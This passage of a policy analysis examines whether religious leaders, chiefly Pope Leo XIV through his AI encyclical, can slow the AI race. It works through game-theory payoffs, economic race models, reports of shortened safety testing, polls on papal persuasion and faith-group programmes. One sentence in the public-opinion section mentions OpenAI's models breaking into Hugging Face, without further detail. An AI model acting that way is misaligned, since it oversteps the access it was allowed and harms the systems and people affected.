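Exhortation tries to change what people believe or care about, which in the example means changing L. A company that counts only its own losses in a disaster might have an L of 2, and a pope or pastor could persuade its leaders to count the victims as well. But raising L only from 2 to 5 doesn't change anyone's behaviour, even though the labs' leaders sincerely care more. Anyone who judged the appeal by the labs' conduct would conclude that it had failed, but a little more persuasion could then have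 a large effect.

Assurance gives each lab a reason to expect the other to be careful. With L at 10, a lab should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than 40%. With L at 6 it would need to be about 91% sure, and with L at 14 only about 11% sure. So exhortation and assurance can partly replace each other, because a lab that fears disaster more needs less trust in its rival.

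Leo's attack on "false realism" fits the trust dilemma well, because two labs that would both prefer care can end up racing only because each expects the other to race. Someone both sides respect could help by bringing them together. The AI employees who asked in July 2026 for tools to make a coordinated slowdown possible were also asking for a form of assurance. But none of this helps when L is 2, because a lab would then go fast even if it were certain that its rival would be careful, and the rival's promises of care would only make speed more tempting.

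A government can change the payoffs by penalizing labs that go fast. With L at 2, a penalty above 0.7 makes care the better reply to a careful rival. Above 1.4, care is better whatever the rival does, because a fast lab facing a fast rival then gets less than the 0.8 it would get from care. A penalty between 0.7 and 1.4 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so even a weak law could be worth having if somebody else can build trust between the labs.

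These are expected penalties, so if inspectors catch only one fast lab in four, the fine has to be above 5.6, more than half the value of winning. Religious leaders can campaign for a law that imposes such fines. The labs may welcome one, because a large enough penalty makes them both careful, so neither is fined and each gets 4.3 instead of 2.2. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of the economists behind a 2026 model of the race, told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies may support rules because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". If so, a company's call for regulation can be good advice even when it is self-interested.

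Making winning matter less would also change the payoffs. If the loser received more than a third of the prize, care would be the better choice in the example even with L at 2 and no penalty. This is the closest equivalent in the mathematics to what Leo calls disarming AI.

### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out verification, because each lab chooses once and never learns what the other is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. The safe level of capability rises steadily, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm exceeds it. They find the same pattern as with the thresholds for L. When the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. When it is high, they can't keep racing unconditionally. In between, either outcome is possible.

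In that middle range, each firm can keep to a safe pace because it knows that cheating would make the other start racing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms hide new models for a while before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival notices, and if the delay is long enough, the firms can no longer trust each other to go slowly. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, but their teams choose only once, so knowledge only tells a team how much risk it needs to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond to one another.

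Hidden models are a real possibility. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that employees worry about systems the public hasn't seen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy. If so, a race would also weaken the means of ending it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts money from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of artificial general intelligence. A firm that stayed out would suffer in a disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. This might explain why executives who warn of catastrophe keep building, even if they are sincere.

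Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three labs from the point when AI automates the engineering of machine learning to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs cover this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they should not be quoted as estimates of the real danger. The comparison is still interesting because Gan counts only the labs' own payoffs, leaving out everyone else's losses, and the labs would still prefer a much slower pace if all of them had to keep to it.

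Gan also separates two reasons for haste. A lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing most of the gap to 6%. This gives some support to the idea that disarming AI would also slow it down. But the size of the effect depends on the order in which the two causes are removed. If each lab is first made to count all the danger from its own research, ending the contest for the prize closes only about 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, it closes about 65%.

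With several labs, it is also unclear whether one lab's restraint would spread. Wioletta Dziuda and her colleagues think that if a company can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response to a small act of restraint depends on the prize. Among three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab would have anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. This matters for anyone hoping that other labs will follow one that has been persuaded to slow down, because moral appeals usually reach some companies before others.

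The example also leaves out other *gains from safety*, since care only slows development and lowers risk. A careful lab might also win customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this possibility by assuming that buyers sometimes find out which developers ignored precautions and refuse their products. Safety research can also make later systems less dangerous, so delay has a value that the example leaves out.

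Better safety can lead labs to race harder, though. In Gan's model, when every lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the labs also coordinated their speed. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't limit speed.

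*Unequal values* may be the most important omission for religious campaigners. Both labs in the example have the same L, and Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Suppose an appeal raises one lab's L to 20 and leaves the other's at 2. The persuaded lab will be careful and its rival will be fast. The chance of disaster falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but the unpersuaded lab now has an 80% chance of winning if there is no disaster. Thiel's complaint about Leo's audience is a version of this problem.

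### An experiment with people

People may not calculate as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or drew. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

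Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But they were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another.

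If executives behave in the same way, telling them that AI is more dangerous than they thought may be less effective than showing them that their rivals are being careful. However, the findings about opponents and race position came from unplanned, exploratory analyses. The players also risked setbacks only to themselves, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a warning that they will harm others, which is the warning religious leaders usually give.

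### Whether companies shortened their testing

The best evidence that competition has shortened safety testing concerns OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays an April 2025 Financial Times investigation, which found that testers who used to have months now had days. Eight people familiar with the work told the newspaper that testing was less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the later o3 model. It also reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

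A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing weren't very fair. Testing can get quicker without getting worse, for example if software takes over manual work, but that wouldn't explain why people involved thought it had become less thorough. The sources' account is good evidence that competition shortened testing at one company, though it compares only two models and doesn't show whether testing would lengthen again if rivals fell behind.

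Other changes at OpenAI that month are harder to interpret. Obsolete noted that the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that it also decided to stop assessing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people. Both changes reduced what outsiders could learn about a new model's risks, but neither shows that OpenAI was responding to a competitor.

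Pressure from investors could produce the same haste. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they had to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. A monopolist that had made similar promises to investors would be in a hurry too.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep those risks acceptably low. Anthropic then dropped the commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and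 adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

That is direct evidence that competition can weaken a promise, but not that it shortens tests. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases in which competitors were less careful. They also welcome the new reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, which the company promised to publish every three to six months.

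Anthropic's policy now resembles a player's strategy in the trust dilemma. The company recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry and promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. That promise means little until someone can check what the others are doing. Williams and Freund also conclude that if Anthropic believes its own diagnosis, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

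Companies do sometimes hold back a release. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* is about a new model that OpenAI stopped releasing because of safety concerns. None of the formal models rules this out, since even a racing lab will avoid a risk that is large enough compared with the prize. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily slow development, because a lab can still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

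## Effects on public debate and opinion

Legislators are more likely to pass a law when voters want it, and a law with penalties could make AI labs more careful even if their executives remained unpersuaded. Religious leaders could therefore affect the AI race by changing public opinion alone. Large majorities of Americans want more caution and more regulation, but most of them seem to have wanted this before Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. The best evidence on whether popes change minds comes from experiments about climate change and poverty rather than AI.

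### Experiments with a pope's name

These experiments randomly assign people to see the same message attributed either to the pope or to someone else. The groups should therefore be similar in age, faith and politics, and any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance comes from the attribution.

The political scientist David Buckley ran an experiment on US Catholic voters in late 2015, a few months after Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment. Some received a message about climate change from Francis, and others received one from unnamed environmental elites. Francis's message made Catholics more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. On average, it had no significant effect on what they thought was causing climate change or on whether they wanted the government to act.

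Francis's message did, however, make Catholics who supported him substantially more likely to blame human activity, see a moral issue, and want government action. The lack of a clear average effect suggests that other Catholics ignored the message or reacted against it.

Italian researchers tested whether a papal endorsement affected support for a specific policy. At Easter 2020, during Italy's first COVID-19 lockdown, Pope Francis had written in a letter that it might be time to consider a universal basic wage. Between 17 April and 15 May, the researchers asked 4,601 people whether they favoured a universal basic income for every worker, including temporary and self-employed ones. They told 2,254 respondents that Pope Francis had proposed it and the other 2,347 that "some people" had.

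In the group that saw the pope's name, 26.0% were totally in favour, compared with 20.9% in the other group. Seeing his name raised average support by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly in favour), a small but statistically significant effect.

A pope's influence on policy opinions seems to depend mainly on whether people trust him, and only a little, if at all, on whether they belong to his Church. Francis's name raised support by 0.21 among people who gave him 10 out of 10 for trust and lowered it by 0.17 among people who gave him 0. If the effect changes steadily in between, as the researchers' model assumes, it becomes positive at a trust score of about 4.5. His name also raised support by 0.20 among people at the far left of the political scale and had no effect among right-wing people. Practising Catholics responded slightly more than others, but the difference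 could easily be due to chance.

The true effect could be larger or smaller than these figures. Italian newspapers had covered the Easter letter before the survey began, so some respondents in the comparison group probably knew whose idea it was, which would hide part of the effect. But that group saw the idea credited only to "some people". A popular footballer or a well-known economist might also have raised support, in which case part of the effect comes from having any respected sponsor. The researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, and they measured trust in Francis after the experiment, although trust was similar in both groups.

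Mrchkovska, Dolšak and Prakash got a different result in the same country. They showed Italians a moral message from *Laudato Si'* and asked whether they would support a petition for a meat tax. On average the message made no substantial difference, and among highly religious people it reduced support. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that a basic income gives people money while a meat tax takes it away. Another is that Francis had proposed a basic wage, but his encyclical doesn't mention a meat tax, so people had to connect the principle to the policy themselves. If the second reason is right, *Magnifica Humanitas* is less likely to win votes for a particular AI bill, because Leo named few specific measures.

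American studies of *Laudato Si'* found that moral perceptions changed more easily than other opinions. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues briefly exposed part of a nationally representative sample to Pope Francis's climate message. This made people more likely to see climate change as a moral issue and to feel some responsibility for causing it, but overall no more likely to feel responsible for reducing it. The moral effect was strongest among Republicans, but only Democrats felt more personal responsibility.

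Edward Maibach and colleagues surveyed Americans in March and October 2015, before and after Pope Francis published his encyclical Laudato Si'. In October, Americans were slightly more concerned about climate change and slightly more likely to believe it was happening, and the change was bigger among Catholics. Americans' views on the cause of climate change stayed the same. The survey had no comparison group, and Francis visited the United States that September, so it can't separate the encyclical's effect from that of the visit or anything else that happened that year.

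Nan Li and colleagues found no direct link between knowing about the encyclical and agreeing with Francis about the climate. Democrats considered him more credible on the subject than Republicans did, and Republicans tended to reject his message even when they were Catholic. People whose religious leader contradicts their party can resolve the conflict by trusting the leader less.

### How many people hear the message

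Researchers show the message to people in an experiment, but most of the public may never come across an encyclical. In July 2015, a month after Francis published *Laudato Si'*, 40% of American Catholics and 31% of all adults knew about it, according to WWRN's *Most US Catholics don’t know about the pope’s climate views*. Only 23% of the Catholics who knew about it, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard of it at Mass, even though Francis had called on the Church to take up his message.

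Awareness of the encyclical doesn't seem to have grown since. In a December 2023 poll of 1,342 Catholic adults, only a third had heard of it (Christian, 2024, *U.S. Catholics say environmental justice important*). People who went to Mass more often were more likely to know about Church teaching on the environment, so parishes do pass some of it on.

Low awareness makes a papal effect hard to detect in a national poll. Suppose Leo's encyclical raised strong support for AI regulation by 5 percentage points among people who heard about it, as Francis's name did for basic income in Italy. If 31% of Americans heard about it, strong support would rise by only about 1.6 points nationally. An ordinary national poll has a margin of error of 3 points or more, so it would probably miss the change. The 5-point assumption is rough. The effect could be larger, because news reports carry a pope's arguments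 as well as his name, or smaller, because people forget the news.

### From climate to AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how messages from religious leaders affect opinions about AI. The closest study is a poll from the week after the encyclical. Between 29 May and 1 June, The Economist/YouGov (2026) showed 1,604 adult US citizens five statements about AI. Two came from Leo and the others from prominent AI leaders and critics, but the pollsters lightly edited the statements and didn't say who had made them.

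Most respondents (83%) agreed that AI has no feelings and no inner understanding of things such as love and friendship, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for relationship and love. YouGov (2026) found that Americans who liked Pope Leo and those who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates, and suggested that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other parts of his papacy.

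The pollsters did not put Pope Leo's name on the statements, so the results show that the two ideas are popular on their own. If the pollsters had included his name for a random half of the sample, they could have measured its effect. Leo's name might make the ideas more popular, or it might put off the 23% of respondents who had an unfavourable opinion of him, as Francis's name put off Italians who didn't trust him. In *Poll*, a report for the Catholic agency OSV News, Scanlon nevertheless wrote that 61% of Americans "said they agreed with Pope Leo", although most of them probably didn't know that they were agreeing with him.

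Agreement with these statements also reveals little about people's views on the AI race. One statement is about what AI is and the other is about using it, and neither mentions competition, regulation or a slower pace. Majorities also agreed with two technology executives. Sundar Pichai of Google remarked that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and 65% accepted this view, which someone could easily hold while also agreeing with Leo.

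The climate experiments may be a poor guide to what a proper AI experiment would find. Climate change already divided the American parties in 2015, so Francis was asking many Republicans to disagree with their own party. Opinion about AI is less partisan. In the same Economist/YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought that AI was advancing too quickly. A Republican who agreed with Leo about the pace of AI would have agreed with most of the party. Republican opinion could change now that President Trump has called the fear of AI a hoax.

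Leo also has fewer people left to convince. Only 1% of respondents thought AI was advancing too slowly, and 22% thought the pace was about right. An appeal for caution can still make people care more about a view they already hold, or persuade them to accept the downsides of caution, but it can't greatly increase the number who hold that view.

Some differences between AI and climate change could make a papal message about AI more effective. *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical on climate change* (2015) found that very few Americans regarded global warming as a matter of religion, social justice or poverty, although most thought it appropriate for the pope to take a public position on it. AI raises questions about what makes human beings special, and more people might accept a pope as an authority on those. Many people have also had less time to form firm opinions about AI,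 and a cue from someone they trust usually influences them more when their opinions are weak.

But a message that sounds like party politics might lose that advantage. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Feel About Religion’s Influence in Government and Public Life* (2026) found that in April 2026 most Americans wanted churches to stay out of day-to-day politics and not endorse candidates. A general letter about human dignity probably seems less partisan to them than a bishop's campaign for a particular bill, even though the bill is what would change the law.

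### Polls before and after the encyclical

In the Economist/YouGov poll, 65% of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. On 9–11 May, two weeks before the encyclical, 71% had said in answer to a similar question that AI was moving too fast. The 6-point drop suggests that Leo did not make Americans more worried about the pace.

The polls don't establish that Leo reassured people. The later poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the earlier one had the same margin, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points between them, and the difference in wording could easily account for the rest. The comparison makes a large, immediate shift towards Leo's position unlikely, but it can't rule out a small shift or one that took longer than a week.

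Other polls show that Americans wanted caution well before May 2026. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a December 2025 Fox News survey of registered voters that presented the choice much as supporters and critics of the AI race do. About eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Leo's encyclical came later, so it can't explain the result. The survey also weakens the claim that voters want to win the race at any cost, although a question that told people China was about to take the lead might have had a different result.

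Another poll, published by Fox News three days after the encyclical, found that 40% of registered voters considered it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and 37% very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The timing isn't evidence of Leo's influence, since pollsters need time to interview people and analyse their answers.

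Voters also formed opinions early on preempting state AI laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which researches marriage and family life, surveyed 1,000 voters in June 2025, 2,000 in September and 1,000 in November, and each time found overwhelming opposition to preemption in both parties. Faith leaders wrote to Congress against preemption in June and November of that year, so they were mostly expressing a view voters already held.

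Catholics may also have agreed with Leo before he wrote. In March 2026 ACS Technologies surveyed 1,500 Americans, about 315 (21%) of whom were Catholic. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study* (2026) reports that the Catholics were most open to AI that helps parish staff with communication, administration and analysing information. Their support fell when AI appeared to replace human relationships. In its press release, ACS Technologies (2026) suggested that many Catholics "already share" Leo's conviction that AI should serve people rather than replace them.

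If they did, Leo didn't need to persuade them. But the company sells church-management software, so it has a commercial interest in finding Catholics who welcome AI in the parish office. The questions about parish life also don't show what Catholics think about regulating AI labs.

There is little evidence on how support for AI regulation varies with religion. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the public and AI researchers about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as feelings. Among the public, more religious people were more likely to support regulating such systems now and to support banning them. Among AI researchers, more religious people were more likely to want governments to encourage the development of such systems. Both results are adjusted for age, gender, political orientation and use of generative AI. Religious people outside the industry may be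 a natural audience for Leo, but the opposite result among researchers suggests that faith alone doesn't make someone cautious about AI. People who favour banning AI that can feel might also still want their country to win the race to build other kinds of AI.

By September 2026 several polls showed strong support for restrictions. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, cites a CNN poll in which 71% of Americans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI development. She also cites a Politico poll in which a plurality of US adults, whatever their political leanings, wanted to pause AI development. Politico found similar results in Canada and Europe. A majority of the US adults polled also saw "a real risk the technology could destroy humanity".

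That last result looks very different from the Economist/YouGov poll, in which only 22% of respondents agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. The wording is a simpler explanation than a change in opinion over the summer. Politico asked about a risk, while the Economist/YouGov statement, based on a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts certain death. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe should agree with the first and disagree with the second.

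Even a real change between June and September would be hard to credit to Leo, because in those months OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 AI employees published a warning about the race, and the heads of three leading labs backed a slowdown. The National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* describes Leo's emphasis on regulation as "aligned with American public sentiment", citing a University of Pennsylvania study in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little. The word "aligned" fits because Leo may have influenced the public, the public may have influenced Leo, or both may have responded to the same events.

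### Popularity and persuasion

If trust decides whether people follow a pope's lead, Leo's popularity limits what he can achieve, and several organisations have measured it. Pew's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) analyses a survey of 9,750 US adults, including 1,848 Catholics, that began the day after the encyclical came out. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* uses a survey from earlier in May, and PRRI's *2026 American Identity Presentation Slides* (2026) give the dates. AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) has the earliest figures, from the first weeks of his papacy.

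| Dates of survey | Source | All US adults favourable to Leo | US Catholics favourable to Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 June 2025 | AP-NORC | 44% | 65% |
| August 2025 | Smith (Pew) | – | 84% |
| 1–18 May 2026 | PRRI | 56% | 71% |
| 26 May–1 June 2026 | Smith (Pew) | – | 78% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | The Economist/YouGov | 55% | – |

The 7-point difference in Leo's popularity among Catholics between the third and fourth rows probably comes from PRRI's and Pew's different methods, not from the encyclical. PRRI counted people with "very or somewhat favorable" views, while Pew counted those with "very" or "mostly" favourable ones. Pew's figures show a fall from 84% to 78% since the previous summer.

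Pollsters can get very different results. In 2015 PRRI found that 67% of Americans and 90% of Catholics liked Pope Francis. AP-NORC's figures for Francis that October were close to the 44% and 65% it found for Leo ten years later, so the two pollsters differed by more than 20 points on the same pope in the same year. AP-NORC's June 2025 survey suggests one reason, because 46% of respondents said they didn't know enough about Leo to have an opinion. Only polls that repeat the same question in the same way can show whether a pope's standing has changed.

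Pew found that Catholics' views of Pope Leo changed most among Republicans and people who lean Republican. The share of this group with a favourable view of him fell from 84% to 72%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6% to 22%. Among Catholics who are Democrats or lean Democratic, the favourable share fell only from 89% to 84%. The survey followed a public quarrel between Leo and Trump over the war in Iran, which is a more likely cause than a letter about AI published one day before the interviews began. The survey also found that 39% of Catholic Republicans thought Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration.

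Leo's disagreement with Trump about Iran may have reduced the pope's influence over Republicans on AI, even though most of them share his worries about it. Buckley's experiment and the Italian one both suggest that a pope persuades people who already trust him and may repel people who don't. Losing influence over Republicans could weaken Leo's influence on AI policy, because they hold the White House and their voters' opinions are the most likely to matter to Trump. Francis had an easier audience in 2015, when 90% of Catholic Republicans viewed him favourably, according to PRRI. Even then, most of the climate studies found modest effects.

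PRRI found that 67% of Catholics who like Leo have an unfavourable view of Trump, compared with 40% of those who dislike Leo. The two groups also differ on immigration and the Iran war. If a future poll finds that Catholics who like Leo are keener on AI regulation than those who dislike him, their politics might explain the difference.

### Attention and framing

Leo's letter attracted attention online. His post about it on X had more than 21 million views within days, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo’s New Doctrine on AI* (2026). The Associated Press's *‘Love My Woke Pope’* (2026) describes an Instagram video, with more than 3 million views, in which the Boston comedian Isabel Thurston and a friend drank margaritas while studying a printed copy of the letter. Saint Hoax, a meme account with more than 3 million followers, posted a video about Leo's call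 to disarm AI.

New Lines Magazine later refers to "21 million people", but one person can account for several views, and someone who saw the post may not have opened the encyclical. Follower counts are an even weaker measure, because many followers will never have seen the video. The magazine was also unsure whether the attention reflected any new popularity for Leo as a religious figure.

People also choose what to watch and share. The Associated Press linked the enthusiasm to a feeling, especially among young people, that few leaders take the consequences of AI seriously. Thurston said that people had "really been looking for a response to AI". If so, they were already worried. Leo may still have given them arguments and a memorable word, "disarm", and shown them that a world leader shared their concern. This could make them more willing to speak up or contact a politician, but it wouldn't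 appear in a poll that only counts how many people agree.

The evidence on press coverage consists mostly of examples. The Catholic Herald (2026) compared the causes, values and remedies that several publications emphasised in their coverage of the letter. The New York Times faulted the letter as "disappointingly mild", while Forbes read it as a warning of "moral, social collapse". The Associated Press's first report, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026), emphasised regulation and developers' duty to put the common good before profit.

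A Forbes reader and a New York Times reader could both truthfully tell a pollster that they had heard about the encyclical, even if they had learned very different things about it. This is another reason why surveys comparing people who know about an encyclical with people who don't are weaker evidence than experiments, in which researchers control what everyone reads. To test whether Leo changed the debate, a researcher could take a large sample of news stories about AI from before and after 25 May and count how many discussed competition, concentrated power or gaps in the law. The count would have to exclude stories about the encyclical itself, since they would raise it even if Leo had no influence on other coverage.

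AI had not become a leading issue for voters by September 2026, despite the attention it received. In a New York Times/Siena poll that Scanlon cites in *Washington Letter*, 61% of voters opposed building data centres for AI, but fewer than 1% named AI or data centres as the most important issue to their vote. Economic issues came first. A politician could therefore disagree with most voters about AI regulation without losing many of them. The Times noted that the news had changed quickly between when it interviewed voters and when it published the poll, because AI executives had begun voicing new concerns.

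## Faith groups, campaign organisations and AI companies

Religious leaders can work with campaign groups or AI companies to influence AI without first winning over the public. These organisations have staff, money and access that most clergy lack. They also choose whom to invite and what to discuss, so some of what reaches Congress or the newspapers as religious opinion began as a project of a campaign group or company.

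### The Future of Life Institute's programme

The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence, runs a programme for traditional religions under William Jones. The programme publishes essays by religious thinkers, organises meetings and supports religious groups that want to work on AI. The institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* justifies this work on the grounds that about 84% of the world's people follow or believe in a traditional religion, but religious views are "largely absent from strategic AI discussions". It also describes the current path of AI as the accidental result of "a great race to maximise profits", so religious leaders who join the programme are working with an organisation that already has a settled view of the race.

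| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Vatican City | Max Tegmark, the institute's president, urged the Church to draw a clear line between helpful AI tools and a "digital god" |
| November 2024 | Abuja | Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that religious leaders should take the lead in steering the country's approach to AI |
| May 2025 | Washington | Tegmark and Johnnie Moore shared a panel at the conference where Moore launched the evangelical letter to Trump |
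| July 2025 | Nairobi | Jones led sessions on the AI race for 25 African bishops and archbishops |
| September 2025 | Vatican City | A working group that included Tegmark appealed to Pope Leo for "moral red lines" |
| September 2025 | Haridwar | Indian politicians and spiritual thinkers met AI experts ahead of India's AI summit |
| November 2025 | Salt Lake City | Latter-day Saint leaders and scholars, including Gerrit Gong, discussed the risks of AI |

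Paolo Benanti assembled the September working group at the Vatican. Its members also included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The group's red lines included a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Less than six weeks later, the Rome joint statement and the institute's Statement on Superintelligence came out on the same day. The working group is a likely source of the ideas the two statements share, but only the drafts could confirm this.

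The link to Gong is weaker. Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative that the institute supports, coordinated the Salt Lake City meeting. Six months later, Gong criticised "winner takes all" competition in Athens. But he may well have held that view already, and he promoted a benchmark there rather than the institute's prohibition.

The programme also overlaps with the G20 Interfaith Forum's survey of religious views, which Jones helped to write. The survey's main Muslim argument, that people must remain free to refuse AI, had already appeared in an essay on the institute's website in September 2024, so the survey isn't independent evidence of what Muslim thinkers believe.

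The institute also makes grants. In October 2025 it backed a project by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics. The partners planned courses, discussion guides and short videos for congregations, according to the think tank's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). For the first year they chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. They named the grant programme, "Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI", but didn't announce the size of the grant.

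They also planned a "civic engagement hub" to tell people about public consultations on AI, which could turn religious education into pressure on lawmakers. If a regulator later receives hundreds of comments from mosques in Seattle, the commenters may be sincere, but the grant will partly explain why there are so many.

In June 2026 the institute's religions team invited clergy, computer scientists and policy specialists to Washington to discuss *Magnifica Humanitas*. Vish and Khan (2026) wrote about the gathering for the think tank in *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*. They liked the encyclical's idea of "digital sobriety", or restraint in using platforms designed to capture attention. But they objected that it treats AI use as a personal choice, when AI also calls for national and global policy. They planned to publish their course for evangelicals and Muslims that November.

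### The Rome Call

The best-known agreement between religious bodies and technology companies is the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia signed it on 28 February 2020 for the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works on bioethics. Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM and Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also signed, according to Rome Call's *The First Signatories*. Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of Rome Call AI document* (2021) also lists Italy's minister for technological innovation as a signatory.

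The signatories commit to transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy, according to the Holy See Press Office's (2024) summary. Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation in 2021 to promote the call. Religious leaders signed in 2023 and 2024, and the foundation has also recruited more companies, including Qualcomm and, in October 2025, Salesforce.

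Nobody appears to check whether the signatories keep their word. The RenAIssance Foundation doesn't seem to inspect companies, require reports from them or remove those that fall short. It has measured progress by who joins. In its report on the year to October 2023, the foundation named the interreligious signing of that January as the main event (RenAIssance Foundation, 2024). Salesforce signed more than five years after the first signing. Celebrating the addition, Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, said that the point was "translating ethics into practice" and not just stating abstract principles (quoted in Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025)).

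A foundation that wanted to check compliance would first have to define each principle as something an outsider can observe. "Transparency", for example, could mean telling customers that they are talking to a machine, publishing a safety report before each release or disclosing the training data. A company could do the first, refuse the other two and still call itself transparent.

The lack of checks also limits what the call could do about the AI race, even if it included a principle about speed. If nobody checks that a company is keeping its pledge, its rivals have little reason to slow down, even when every signatory is sincere.

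### Clergy and Claude's constitution

Anthropic has gone further than other AI companies in consulting religious people about a particular product. In January 2026 it published the constitution it uses to train Claude. *Claude's constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) names Amanda Askell as the primary author and also credits several Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) notes that two of the 15 outside reviewers are Catholic clergy. Brendan McGuire is a priest in Silicon Valley with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and Paul Tighe is an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology.

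Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026) credits McGuire with contributing to the drafting, which could mean anything from writing a paragraph to making a few comments. Anthropic does not appear to have identified any passage that McGuire or Tighe changed, so the acknowledgement shows that they had a chance to influence the document, but not that they did.

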